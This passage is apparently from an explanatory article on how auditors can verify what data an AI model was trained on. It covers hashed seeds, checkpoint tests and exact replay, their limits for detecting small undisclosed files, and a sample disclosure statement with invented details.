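1. The developer hashes every file and combines the hashes, together with a short random number, into a seed. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
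2. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It later gives the checkpoints, data and code to the auditor.
3. The auditor tests each checkpoint on about 1% of the data that the model had supposedly just trained on. A model predicts recent training data unusually well, so a checkpoint without this effect is suspicious.
4. The auditor repeats the training between a few checkpoints, especially where the weights changed by an unusual amount, and compares the results.

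Changing one character in one file produces a different seed and reshuffles all the data, so a dishonest developer can't swap `fees.c` for another file afterwards. The rest of the log would no longer match. The tests in the first three steps added only 1.3% to the cost of training, though repeating parts of the training costs extra.

The method is good at catching large lies, and it caught developers who invented checkpoints or joined two training runs together. It is much worse at catching a small amount of extra data, since the auditor can't test a checkpoint on files the auditor doesn't know about. The smallest addition in the experiments was GitHub code equal to 5% of one of 18 segments of a small model's training. In a run of 30 trillion tokens, the same proportion would be about 83 billion tokens. A decompiled game of 5 million tokens is nearly 17,000 times smaller.

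Choi and colleagues say that the method "cannot yet detect copyright violations". It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, so nobody can hash it in advance. The auditor must also see the developer's data, weights and code, though a secure computer that both sides trust might reduce that problem.

Replaying the entire run would leave fewer gaps, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that checking every checkpoint amounts to repeating the training. It also says companies are likely to be reluctant to hand over the records.

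Exact replay could make partial checks much stronger. Choi and colleagues had to allow for small differences between runs, and a small amount of hidden data can fit within that allowance. Microsoft AI says that its pre-training runs produce models identical to the last bit when the hardware, software and settings are the same. If replay is that exact, even one undisclosed file would almost certainly change the result. An auditor may not always need identical hardware. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reproduced the training of a small language model exactly on different types of processor.

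The auditor would still have to replay the right part of the run. Suppose the auditor replays 20 of 200 segments at random, using a tenth of the original training compute. If the hidden file is in one segment, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. If the program's files are scattered over 20 segments, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 89%. Microsoft promises identical results only for pre-training, because its reinforcement learning is asynchronous, with different parts of the system running at their own pace.

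A successful proof shows that the disclosed data produced the model. Someone still has to search that data for the billing program, and if the search misses a tidied copy, every proof will pass.

### Wording that the evidence supports

The developer's reply to the billing company should name the program, the data searched and the methods, give the search's success rate, and admit what it didn't cover. With invented details, it could read:

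> In May 2026, an outside auditor searched the training data of Model X for versions 3.0 to 3.4 of your billing program. The search covered all 2.1 billion files that we used in pre-training and post-training, and we deposited a signed list of those files before training began. The auditor looked for exact copies, near-duplicates with the names removed, and 60 rare messages and constants, and found no file that came from your program. In a trial beforehand, the same search found 198 of 200 hidden copies of raw decompiler output, but only 142 of 200 copies that an AI model had tidied. With output filters turned off, Model X reproduced none of 500 functions from your program in 1,000 attempts each. Two models from other companies generated 4% of our post-training data, and we could not check what those models were trained on. We therefore can't rule out that Model X learned from a rewritten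 copy of your program. If you send us evidence that it did, we will investigate and correct this statement if necessary.
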